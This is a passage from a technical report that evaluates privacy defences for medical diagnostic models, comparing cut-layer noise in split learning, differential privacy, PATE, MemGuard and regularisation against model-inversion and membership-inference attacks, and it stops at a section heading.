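Keeping the weights secret protected patients better than adding noise to the weights. When the attacker could only query the Texas network, its predictions rarely gave a clear improvement over imputation. The best such attack inferred ethnicity correctly for 74% of all patients, compared with 72% for both imputation and answering "not Hispanic" every time. An attacker with very little data may still gain something from queries. Hospitals that train a network together also can't keep its weights secret from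 one another.

The medical evidence is limited. The warfarin and Texas studies both used tabular patient data, so they don't show what an attacker could infer from a network that analyses scans. Jayaraman and Evans tested only one privacy budget, and their target, ethnicity, is less sensitive than many diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues' test on clinical notes used more sensitive targets and matched outsiders, and the same design would suit a test of private training.

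### Removing the attribute from the features

A developer who wants to protect outsiders as well has to reduce what the model reveals about the population. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs is the simplest approach, but other inputs can act as proxies for it. Race and ethnicity were so closely linked in the Texas records that Jayaraman and Evans left out race when they tested attacks on ethnicity.

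A more thorough method trains two networks against each other. An adversary network tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the features that the diagnostic network computes. The diagnostic network learns to make good diagnoses while making the adversary fail, by minimising

$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}}$$

where each $L$ is a network's error and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to hiding the attribute.

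If this works, an attacker can't read the attribute from any patient's features, whether or not that patient's record trained the network. It could therefore also protect patients whose features are sent to a server for diagnosis, as noise at the cut layer is usually meant to do. It doesn't limit membership inference, and it offers no proof of protection, since a larger adversary network with more data might still recover the attribute. The attacker can also still impute the attribute from other facts about the patient.

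This defence should reduce accuracy more when the diagnosis depends more on the hidden attribute. Warfarin dosing is close to the worst case. According to earlier research that Fredrikson and colleagues cite, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, explain 54% of the variation in dose between patients. If the features contained no trace of VKORC1, the model could not adjust the dose for it. Hiding ethnicity from a network that looks for pneumonia should reduce accuracy less, because the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray depend little on ethnicity. Neither Fredrikson and colleagues nor Jayaraman and Evans tested this defence, so they give no figure for the loss of accuracy.

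## What does noise at the cut layer of a split network protect?

Noise at the cut layer makes it harder for the server in a split network to rebuild patients' scans from the activations it receives. The hospital can add noise during training to protect the patients whose scans train the model, or during use to protect the patients being diagnosed. Light noise has reduced diagnostic accuracy moderately, but it gives no proven privacy guarantee. On chest X-rays, noise strong enough for differential privacy at ε = 8 left the diagnoses little better than guesses.

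### Turning activations back into images

A server that follows the protocol needs pairs of images and activations to train a reconstruction network. It could get them by running its own images through a copy of the hospital's layers, or with help from another hospital that has a copy (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*).

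The team tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An attacker with 250 examples could usually tell which digit an image showed, and one with 1,250 recovered many details of the handwriting. Training the attack on 5,000 handwritten letters instead of digits gave blurrier but still recognisable copies. Someone running a server might therefore be able to train the attack on public chest X-rays, without having any from the target hospital.

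Early cuts leak more because the first layers mostly detect edges and textures and keep them in the same arrangement as in the image. Later layers merge neighbouring areas and discard detail. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, cite an attack whose reconstructions had an SSIM (similarity to the original) of 0.83 from activations in the second stage of a network and 0.03 from those in the fourth. But a later cut requires the hospital to do more of the computing, which split learning is partly meant to avoid.

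*Combined Federated and Split Learning in Edge Computing for Ubiquitous Intelligence*, a review, points out that dividing a network between two computers does not make it any harder to invert. Some medical studies nevertheless treat the cut itself as the protection. In *Feasibility study of multi-site split learning for privacy-preserving medical systems*, each hospital runs only the first hidden layer, and the paper calls the resulting activations "encrypted". They are not encrypted, because an attacker can learn to reverse the layer without a secret key.

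### Noise during training or after it

An X-ray submitted for diagnosis usually goes through the network once, but a training image goes through many times. In *DiffusedSplitFed*, for example, each simulated hospital passed its images through the network 12 times in each of ten rounds, so the server received up to 120 sets of activations per image. If the hospital adds fresh noise each time, the server can reduce the noise by averaging the copies. Averaging 120 copies of the same activations would make the noise about 11 times smaller. In practice the weights change between passes, so the activations differ and averaging is less effective.

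Titcombe and colleagues' main defence adds Laplace noise only after training. A hospital can do this without the server's cooperation, but by then the server has already received the training patients' activations without noise. It may have stored them, so even a hospital that took part in a single round remains at risk.

Adding the noise during training protects these patients too and lets the network adapt to it. However, the network may adapt by producing activations so large that the noise has little effect. Accuracy would then recover partly because the protection had weakened.

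Neither version protects patients in the training data from someone who obtains the hospital's own layers, because those layers are trained on the original images. Titcombe and colleagues suggest DP-SGD against that threat.

### Laplace noise on handwritten digits

Titcombe and colleagues trained a small network on 40,000 digits and the attack on 5,000 others. They then added Laplace noise. At a scale of 0.1, the attacker could still reconstruct the digits almost completely. At 0.5, the broad shapes remained but some prominent features disappeared. At 1.0, the noise destroyed the reconstructions.

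They describe the loss of accuracy at a noise scale of about 0.5 as reasonable. When they added the noise during training instead, the network classified 98.2% of digits correctly at scales of 0.1 and 0.5.

These results are weak evidence about medical images. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, and its rough shape is enough to identify it, so noise can hide the details of the handwriting and leave the digit recognisable. A small lung nodule may be visible only in fine detail that the noise would hide. Titcombe and colleagues call for tests on more complex data.

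### Training the network to reveal less

NoPeek, an earlier defence that the same study tested, changes what the network learns instead of adding noise. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, \text{DCor}(x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ its activations, and α the weight of the penalty. DCor is the distance correlation, which is high if very different images also have very different activations, and zero if images and activations are statistically independent. Training therefore favours activations that are useful for the task but resemble the images as little as possible.

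With α = 0.5, the network classified 97.9% of digits correctly, and the distance correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.80 under light noise and no penalty. The attacker's reconstructions still showed clear digits, but they were more generic and lacked details such as a slant.

Titcombe and colleagues recommend NoPeek for networks that detect disease, where the class is sensitive, and noise for face recognition, where the person's identity is sensitive. Their pictures suggest the opposite, because NoPeek hid the individual handwriting but left the class of digit recognisable. In the basic form of split learning, the server computes the diagnosis, so neither defence could hide it from the server.

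Shredder, a 2020 method by Mireshghallah and colleagues, learns what noise to add. According to Titcombe and colleagues, it chooses noise that minimises the mutual information between images and activations, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This can preserve accuracy better than adding equal noise everywhere, because the parts of the activations that matter most for the task can receive less. But mutual information is an average over all images, so it can be low even when the activations reveal a lot about a few unusual patients.

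Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, start from the uncertainty that remains about an image once the attacker has its activations. This is the conditional entropy, $H(x|z)$. They prove that

$$\xi \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e} \exp\left(\frac{2H(x|z)}{d}\right)$$

where ξ is the smallest average squared error per pixel that any attacker can achieve, and $d$ is the number of pixels. If the attacker's remaining uncertainty about each pixel is an independent bell curve with a variance of 0.02, the right-hand side is exactly 0.02.

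The method trains the network to increase an estimate of this entropy, and it can be added to other defences. The table shows results for images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and faces (FaceScrub). The simulated attacker works like the adversary network used to hide attributes, but it tries to reconstruct the images.

| Defence | Accuracy, objects | Attack error, objects | Accuracy, faces | Attack error, faces |
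|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0014 | 86.7% | 0.0011 |
| Noise and NoPeek | 87.2% | 0.0159 | 82.1% | 0.0052 |
| The same, with entropy training | 87.1% | 0.0174 | 82.0% | 0.0075 |
| Noise and simulated attacker | 87.8% | 0.0336 | 80.1% | 0.0155 |
| The same, with entropy training | 87.6% | 0.0355 | 80.3% | 0.0211 |

Entropy training increased the attacker's error by 6 to 9% on objects and 36 to 44% on faces, with almost no further loss of accuracy. The defences it builds on had already reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points.

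The proof does not give a hospital a guaranteed minimum error for its own network. Nobody can calculate the entropy of real images exactly, so Xia and colleagues substitute a chosen value for part of the formula. Their estimate also assumes that the activations form bell-shaped clusters. Their experiments, which used no medical images, confirmed that later cuts leak less. With their defence in place, moving the cut from the first to the third convolutional layer gave much better protection without reducing accuracy.

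### When the noise is differential privacy

Laplace noise provides differential privacy only if the hospital also limits how much the activations can differ between images. Titcombe and colleagues set no such limit, so their noise scales don't correspond to any ε.

Suppose a hospital shrinks each set of activations so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The activations of two different X-rays can then differ by at most 2 in total, and the Laplace mechanism needs noise with a scale of 2/ε. At ε = 10, the scale is 0.2. If the cut layer has 100 activations, their average size is at most 0.01, so the noise on each is typically 20 times as large as the activation.

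The noise has to be this large because the server receives each patient's activations separately. In DP-SGD, noise only has to hide one patient's contribution to a sum over a whole batch. At the cut layer, it has to make each X-ray hard to distinguish from every other possible X-ray, including those with a different diagnosis.

This puts a limit on diagnostic accuracy that private training does not. A diagnosis calculated only from the noisy activations is post-processing, so the same ε applies to it. With δ = 0, an alarm can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. At ε = 1, a network that raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients can therefore detect at most 27% of pneumonia cases. Applying the guarantee to the "no alarm" answers as well gives

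$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This limit is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3, however good the network is. To reach it, the hospital would have to make the diagnosis itself and add noise only to the answer, in which case it would not need the server.

Carlini and colleagues proved more generally that an encoding of individual records cannot be useful and also make the records strongly indistinguishable. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) cite this proof in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* and conclude that designers should aim for the weaker goal of preventing accurate reconstruction.

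Repeated transmissions also use more of the privacy budget. If a training image passes through the network 120 times at ε = 10 each, basic composition gives a total ε of 1,200.

### Heart recordings and chest X-rays

Titcombe and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abuadbba and colleagues, who added noise to the activations of a split network that analysed ECGs. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to roughly 90% at ε = 10, so the share of wrong answers rose about ninefold. This is a large loss of accuracy for a weak privacy guarantee. The guarantee would be weaker still if ε covered each activation separately, because the ε for a whole recording with 100 activations could then be as high as 1,000.

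Lee and Kim tested several defences on 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, cut it after the last convolutional stage, and trained only a simple classifier on the server's side, so the AUROC is modest even without a defence. One attacker trained a second network to reconstruct the X-rays. Another attacker compared activations to judge whether two X-rays came from the same patient. This could link an anonymous scan to a named one without reconstructing either.

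| Defence | Diagnosis AUROC | Reconstruction SSIM | Patient-matching AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 0.722 | 0.635 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 0.722 | 0.647 | 0.610 |
| NoPeek | 0.723 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
| Keyed transform | 0.749 | 0.665 | 0.586 |
| Gaussian noise, ε = 8 | 0.508 | 0.477 | 0.497 |

At ε = 8, the noise removed nearly all the useful information. The attacker's reconstructions still had an SSIM of 0.477, probably because even a generic chest X-ray resembles the original. Light noise removed about 31% of the reconstructions' SSIM above 0.477 and about 14% of the diagnostic AUROC above 0.5.

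Lee and Kim also report an AUROC of 0.591 at ε = 128. They appear to have calculated the noise with the standard formula, which does not hold for an ε this large. An exact calculation for the same noise gives an ε above 400, so the diagnoses were poor even with a much weaker privacy guarantee than the paper states.

The keyed transform uses a secret key to shuffle the positions of the activations and mix their values. It gave the best balance in Lee and Kim's tests, but it is their own method, and at least one of them works for a software company. They also adapted NoPeek to an already trained network, although NoPeek's inventors designed it for use during training.

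### Outlining tumours and organs

*DiffusedSplitFed* tested clipping and Gaussian noise on networks that outline skin lesions, parts of human embryos, and structures in ultrasound scans taken during labour. It measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows results averaged over ten runs, with noise added only to the activations and the stricter of two clipping limits.

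| Standard deviation of the noise | Skin lesions | Embryos | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 0.005 | 0.763 | 0.849 | 0.870 |
| 0.02 | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.841 |
| 0.05 | 0.662 | 0.570 | 0.752 |
| 0.2 | 0.637 | 0.252 | 0.663 |
| 0.3 | 0.358 | 0.228 | 0.617 |

The embryo network, which had by far the fewest training images, lost the most accuracy under strong noise. Clipping may have caused part of the loss, especially on skin lesions, where IoU fell by 0.124 with almost no noise.

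The paper does not calculate ε for these settings. If clipping limited the length of each full set of activations to 1, even the strongest noise would give an ε of about 50 per transmission at δ = 0.00001. The paper also does not test how well an attacker could reconstruct images despite the noise, so the table shows the defence's effect on accuracy but not how much protection it provides.

The paper's own defence adds noise to the activations, then partly removes it with a small diffusion model before sending them. With the simplest version of this defence, IoU rose slightly on all three datasets, to between 0.886 and 0.903. The SSIM of the attacker's reconstructions fell from 0.845 to 0.692 on skin lesions, from 0.762 to 0.537 on embryos and from 0.754 to 0.682 on ultrasound.

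These results may overstate the protection because the attack used only activations from the first of ten rounds. The diffusion model is trained to restore the original activations, so it could reveal more as it improves. The attacker also had no access to the diffusion model.

### Hiding the diagnosis

Noise on activations may not hide the labels, because the gradients that hospitals and servers exchange during training also depend on the labels. *Splitting smarter* (Onireti, Shukla and Das, 2025) tested an attack on a split network that sorted brain MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". The attacker tried each possible label and chose the label whose gradient best matched the real gradient. Without noise, the attack identified every label correctly.

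Onireti and colleagues then added noise to the weights, activations and gradients. The attack's accuracy fell to 68% with exponential noise and to 0% with Cauchy noise, which occasionally takes extremely large values. The researchers describe the defence as differential privacy but report no ε.

An accuracy of 0% is suspicious, since random guessing among four equally common labels would be right about a quarter of the time. An attacker who is always wrong can rule out one label for every patient. The paper reports the network's diagnostic accuracy (95%) only without noise, so it doesn't show whether the protected network was still useful.

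### Stronger attacks and dishonest servers

A defence that stops one attack can fail against another, so testing only one attack can make it seem safer than it is. Lee and Kim tested their transform against an attacker who had its secret key. Inverting the transform directly recovered activations good enough to identify the right X-ray in only 0.1% of cases. A gradual search for activations that would produce the same output succeeded in 99.8% of cases and took about 15 seconds per image.

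Hwang and colleagues also found that this kind of search worked better than a trained reconstruction network when the cut layer had more values than the image, and worse when the layer had fewer.

They therefore prove a limit on the reconstruction error of every possible attack, for a given set of hospital layers and a given amount of noise:

$$\text{average squared error} \ge \frac{1}{d} \text{Tr}\left((\mathbb{E}[I] + S)^{-1}\right)$$

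The matrix $I$ measures how precisely the activations determine the image, and $S$ measures how precisely the attacker can guess it from general knowledge of such images. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each following an independent bell curve with a variance of 1. The hospital sends the first pixel with noise of variance 0.01 and drops the second. The attacker can estimate the first with an error of about 0.01, but can only guess the second, with an error of 1. Hwang and colleagues' formula gives the correct average error of about 0.5. An earlier formula gives a minimum of only 0.02 because it doesn't properly account for the dropped pixel.

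In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack reconstructed images with less error than the new limits. A low limit is a useful warning that images may be easy to reconstruct, but a high one is less informative. On MNIST, for example, an attacker can achieve a fairly low error by drawing white squiggles on a black background, without learning anything about the digit. The limits are also averages over all images, so they don't guarantee protection for each patient.

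All the defences tested above assumed a server that follows the protocol. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which the server sends false gradients during training. These gradients train the hospital's layers to produce activations that the server can already turn back into images. Split learning has no robust way to check that the server is training the network honestly.

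Such a server could also steer the hospital's layers towards larger activations, so that a fixed amount of noise hides less. The hospital can prevent this by clipping the activations itself and scaling the noise to the clipping limit. The differential privacy guarantee then holds whatever the server does to the weights. Hwang and colleagues' limit applies only to the layers for which the hospital calculated it, so the hospital would have to recalculate it whenever training changed those layers.

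## What do changes to the model's outputs protect?

Changing what a finished model reveals can protect the patients whose data trained it, but only some changes guarantee privacy. Adding noise to the weights or the predictions provides differential privacy if the noise is large enough to hide any one patient's influence. Rounding the scores, showing only the most likely diagnosis and altering the scores to confuse an attacker offer no such guarantee, and an attacker can get around all three by using only the predicted diagnosis. None of these defences protects the patient being diagnosed, because their X-ray has already reached the computer that runs the model.

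Researchers use the name "output perturbation" both for noise added once to the finished weights and for fresh noise added to every prediction. The table also includes PATE, a method in which many models vote.

| Defence | Guarantee for training patients | If the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added once to the weights | Differential privacy, for convex models | The guarantee still holds |
| Noise on each prediction | Differential privacy until the budget runs out | The guarantee fails |
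| PATE | Differential privacy | The guarantee holds for the released model but fails if the voting models leak |
| Rounding, top label only, altered scores | None | The protection disappears |

### Noise on the finished weights

To scale the noise, a hospital has to know how far one patient's record can move the weights. It can calculate this for a convex model, whose training error forms a single bowl. Logistic regression is an example. Its weights $w$ minimise

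$$J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error on record $i$ and $n$ is the number of records. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the bowl steeper. If no record's gradient is longer than 1, replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most $2/n$, so the lowest point moves by at most $2/(\lambda n)$.

With λ = 0.01, that distance is 0.02 for 10,000 patients and 0.4 for 500. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise added to each weight must have a standard deviation of about 0.19 for 10,000 patients and 3.9 for 500. A larger λ reduces the noise, but it also pulls the weights towards zero, which can lower accuracy.

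A deep network's error has many local minima, and adding one X-ray to the training data can lead training to a different minimum with very different weights. Even networks that make identical predictions can have very different weights, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Without a useful limit on how much one X-ray can change the weights, nobody can say how much noise to add to them after training, so Abadi and colleagues add noise at each training step instead.

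A hospital can still use the method on part of a deep network, for example by freezing a network trained on public images and fitting a logistic regression to its features. Only the regression, which is convex, then depends on the hospital's patients, and the privacy guarantee holds even if anyone can download the weights. The training software has to minimise the loss almost exactly, because the privacy calculation doesn't cover a model whose training stopped short of the minimum.

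There is little medical evidence on how well output perturbation works. Mohammadi and colleagues list only two healthcare studies that tested it against membership inference, and one of those selected genetic features instead of diagnosing patients.

### Noise on every prediction

A hospital that trained its pneumonia model without differential privacy could add noise to each probability the model returns. In the worst case, one training record could move a prediction from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 1, Laplace noise would shift 61% of predictions by more than 50 percentage points.

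Because the weights are unprotected, every new answer uses more of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 per query, a clinic that makes 100 queries a day would use ε = 10 every day. The hospital could save and reuse its answer to each X-ray to stop attackers from averaging repeated answers, but they could submit slightly altered copies instead.

The noise can be much smaller if each answer combines the outputs of many separately trained models, because each patient's data then affects only one model. The privacy budget still runs out unless the number of answers is fixed in advance.

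### How PATE works

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues solve both problems with Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). They divide the private records into separate groups and train a model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the label of a public image, and a program adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning label. A new model, the student, learns from a fixed number of images labelled this way.

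Doctors use only the student model. Its predictions use no further privacy budget, and its weights can be public. The teacher models must stay secret because they were trained without privacy protection.

Suppose 250 teachers vote on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. One patient can change only one teacher's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. With Laplace noise of scale 20 on each count, ε is 2/20 = 0.1 per vote. (Papernot and colleagues give 0.05 for this noise in their experiments, but their own theorem gives 0.1.) The chance that the noise reverses the result is

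$$\frac{2 + g/20}{4e^{g/20}}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two counts.

| Votes | Gap | Chance of a reversed result |
|---|---|---|
| 200–50 | 150 | 0.1% |
| 170–80 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 150–100 | 50 | 9.2% |
| 130–120 | 10 | 38% |

The noise therefore hardly affects the labels of obvious cases but makes those of ambiguous ones unreliable. The ambiguous cases include those where a doctor would most want help, such as an early pneumonia on which the teacher models disagree.

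PATE needs many teachers. With 25 instead of 250, a 17–8 vote has the same proportions as 170–80, but noise of the same scale reverses it 39% of the time. But more teachers means fewer patients for each one. A hospital with 5,000 X-rays could give each of 250 teachers only 20. Most teachers would also have no examples of a rare finding. The Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR has only 51 training images that show atelectasis, so at least 199 of 250 teachers would be trained without one and would probably vote against atelectasis every time.

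Agreement among the teachers also reduces the privacy loss. If nearly all of them choose the same label, one patient can hardly affect the result. A tighter calculation that takes this into account reduces ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 labels at δ = 0.00001. The new ε depends on the private records, though, so publishing its exact value can reveal something about them. Papernot and colleagues describe a correction for this but leave it out of their reported figures.

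*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) changes the method to release a label only when enough teachers agree. This uses less of the privacy budget and avoids many wrong labels, but it leaves the student model with few ambiguous examples to learn from.

PATE can protect all of a patient's images together without extra noise, whereas DP-SGD usually needs more noise to do so. PATE's privacy proof holds however much one teacher changes, so the hospital only has to put all of a patient's images in the same teacher's training set.

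As with public pretraining data, the guarantee doesn't cover the patients whose images the student learns from. Papernot and colleagues require these images to be public or non-sensitive.

### PATE on medical data

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE by predicting whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained 250 teachers on 34,104 patient records and used the teachers' votes to label 500 others. The student's accuracy was 93.9% at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.8% for a non-private model. All the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than neural networks. Readmission is usually hard to predict, so an accuracy of 94% is surprisingly high and needs confirmation.

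PATE is harder to apply to X-rays because one image can show several findings. If the teachers vote separately on five findings, one patient can influence all five results. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) recommends limiting how many findings each teacher can support on one image, much as DP-SGD clips gradients. The paper also compares DP-SGD with a simpler version of PATE that lacks this limit, using five findings in CheXpert.

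| Method | ε | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private model | None | 0.87 |
| PATE with 50 teachers | 8 | 0.79 |
| An adaptive version of DP-SGD | 8 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary DP-SGD | 8 | 0.58 |

This comparison makes PATE look better than it is, because the DP-SGD result is unusually poor. Berrada and colleagues later reached 0.892 on CheXpert with DP-SGD at ε = 8, using a larger pretrained network and careful tuning. PATE also had the advantage of a pool of public, unlabelled X-rays. The δ in this test was 0.0001, 100 times the value the paper describes as standard for the dataset.

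At strict privacy levels, PATE may produce too few labels to train a student. On everyday photographs with 20 possible labels, the 50 teachers could label no images at ε = 1, 81 at ε = 8 and 403 at ε = 20.

The same paper simulated hospitals that each train a model on their own X-rays. The other hospitals' models then label each hospital's unlabelled images by noisy vote. The table shows the average AUROC.

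| Dataset | Participants | One model trained on all the data | Own data only | After voting, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 50 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 50 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| PadChest | 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Voting recovered little of the accuracy lost by keeping the data apart, and on PadChest it made the models worse. The paper suggests that the votes there were less accurate than the original labels.

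Fay, Sjölund and Oechtering (2020), in *Decentralized Differentially Private Segmentation with PATE*, adapted PATE to outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. Voting on every pixel would need far too much noise, so they compressed each teacher's outline into a short list of numbers. They then averaged the lists, added noise and converted the result back into an outline.

With eight teachers trained on 31 patients each, the student reached a Dice score of 0.785, compared with 0.869 for a non-private network. Private federated learning scored 0.756 at the same privacy level. Most of PATE's loss came from dividing the patients among the teachers, which together scored only 0.811 even without noise. The noise lowered this to 0.799, and training the student lowered it further.

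The privacy guarantee was very weak, with ε = 126 and δ = 0.01. Fay and colleagues calculate that a single-digit ε would require at least 37 teachers. At 31 patients per teacher, that is 1,147 patients, more than three times the number in the whole dataset.

PATE can also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others, as Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) show in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*.

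### Rounded, hidden and altered scores

A hospital can apply simpler defences to a model it has already trained, such as rounding the model's outputs. Rounding 78% to 80% makes little difference to a doctor, but it also removes little of the information an attacker uses.

Showing only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" hides more and leaves plain accuracy unchanged. But a doctor can no longer tell a 51% case from a 99% case or choose a different alarm threshold, and a radiology department can't sort X-rays by urgency. The model from the start of this report has an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If it returns only labels, its AUROC falls to 0.85, the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

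*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) still returns the model's scores but alters them first. The defender trains a membership classifier, as an attacker would. For each query, the defender then searches for a change to the scores that would make this classifier no better than a random guess without changing the top-ranked diagnosis. The change is applied with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a set limit.

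MemGuard's guarantee covers the usefulness of the scores, not privacy. Jia and colleagues prove that the top label stays the same and that the average distortion stays within a set limit, which they call ε, though it is unrelated to the privacy budget. They measure distortion as the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, so with a limit of 0.4, a prediction of 78% pneumonia and 22% healthy could become 58% and 42%. The diagnosis is still pneumonia, but a doctor who sees 58% might order another test instead of starting treatment.

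MemGuard also assumes that the attacker can only query the model. Anyone who obtains the weights can calculate the original scores.

### Attacks that use only the label

The simplest label-only attack calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

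*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) used this label-only attack to retest MemGuard on a network trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records. The network predicted the main procedure correctly for almost 100% of training records and 52% of new ones. MemGuard reduced the accuracy of its inventors' best attack from 74.0% to 50.3%, about as accurate as guessing. The label-only attack was right 74.2% of the time with or without MemGuard.

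*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can get more information from the labels by altering a record and observing when the prediction changes. A network is usually more confident about its training records, so it takes a larger change to alter their predicted labels. For logistic regression, the distance to the point where the label changes reveals exactly the same information as the confidence score, and for deep networks it gives a good approximation.

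The attack on the Texas data randomly changed some of the yes-or-no entries in each record and used 10,000 queries to count how often the label stayed the same.

| Attack | No defence | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Whether the label is correct | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Whether the label survives random changes | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The attack works equally well against rounded scores, because rounding usually does not change the predicted label. These Texas networks overfitted severely, so a better-trained medical network would probably leak less.

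Xu (2023) argues in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* that such results overstate the earlier label-only attacks, because those attacks count every misclassified record as a non-member. The table partly supports this, since checking whether the label was correct already gave 73.9% and the 10,000 queries added only about six points. Even if Xu is right, MemGuard stops neither of the label-only attacks.

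### Limits on access

Limiting the number of queries makes some of these attacks harder. On small photographs, the most accurate single attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per image, which would cost about 25 cents at the prices of a commercial service. They doubt that limits would work, because an attacker can open several accounts. A hospital that gives accounts only to named staff can enforce a limit more easily than a public website can, and it can also look for thousands of nearly identical queries.

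Even a limit of one query per patient may not prevent membership inference. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker first trains several models on similar data, then uses them to find a change to the image that should be just large enough to fool a model that never trained on it. The attacker submits the altered image once. If the target model still gives the correct label, the attacker concludes that the original image was in the training set.

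On a standard set of small photographs, 96.2% of the attack's "member" verdicts were correct, compared with at most 71.4% for earlier label-only attacks. Peng and colleagues obtained the 96.2% at a setting that may identify only slightly more than 1% of the members, and the verdicts would be less reliable if members were a small share of the candidates. Still, the attack shows that a query limit alone can't protect every patient.

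Restricting access is worthwhile because it keeps most outsiders away from the model without reducing diagnostic accuracy. It does not protect against staff who misuse their accounts, and it stops working once somebody copies the weights.

### Regularisation

Regularisation changes training to reduce overfitting, so its effect remains in the weights after release. Common methods penalise large weights (L2 regularisation), switch off random neurons during training (dropout) or stop training early. Adversarial regularisation trains the network to classify records while making a membership attacker fail.

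*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* tested adversarial regularisation on another network trained on the Texas records.

| Training | Accuracy on new patients | Inventors' attack | Best attack in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Early stopping | 47.9% | Not tested | 59.5% |

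The defence appeared to give almost complete protection when tested with its inventors' own attack, but not when tested with the stronger attacks. Stopping training early gave nearly the same protection and slightly better accuracy, and it was less complicated.

Training on altered copies of each image can even help an attacker. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 photographs. Adding shifted copies of them raised its accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%. The usual attacks became less accurate, as expected with less overfitting. But an attack that submitted similarly shifted copies became more accurate, because the network had also learned to recognise those copies. A hospital that trains on shifted or rotated images should include this attack in its tests.

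Of the training methods compared, only strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training consistently reduced membership inference, including for unusual records. Both lowered accuracy considerably when training started from scratch. Differentially private training starting from a pretrained network gave the best balance between accuracy and protection.

### Testing the most exposed patients

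Average attack accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack determines with certainty whether 10 out of 1,000 people were in the training data and guesses for the other 990. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, although those 10 people have no protection.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) tested five defences that lack formal privacy guarantees. They adapted stronger attacks to each defence and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five matched a version of DP-SGD that the researchers had tuned for high accuracy.

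That version of DP-SGD had such a large ε that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. It ranked first because clipping and light noise limit the influence of every record, including the unusual ones. Aerni and colleagues used small everyday photographs, so nobody knows whether the ranking would be the same for medical networks. But the result removes the main argument for defences without guarantees, which is that they protect patients with less loss of accuracy than DP-SGD.

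*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also found that outliers, noisy records and records that are hard to classify are most at risk, and that networks can expose them even when they perform well on new data. The paper proposes further defences for these records. It acknowledges that the defences lack formal guarantees, but suggests they may be useful when accuracy is critical and the alternative is DP-SGD with a loose privacy budget. Aerni and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this until somebody compares these defences directly with DP-SGD.

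Jebreel and colleagues argue that tests based on membership inference exaggerate the risk and lead developers to sacrifice accuracy for defences that are stronger than necessary. This is a reasonable objection to choosing a very strict ε because of one alarming attack result. It gives weaker support for using MemGuard or hiding scores, because these defences also make the model less useful to doctors and do not stop label-only attacks.

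## Which patients bear the remaining risk and the lost accuracy?

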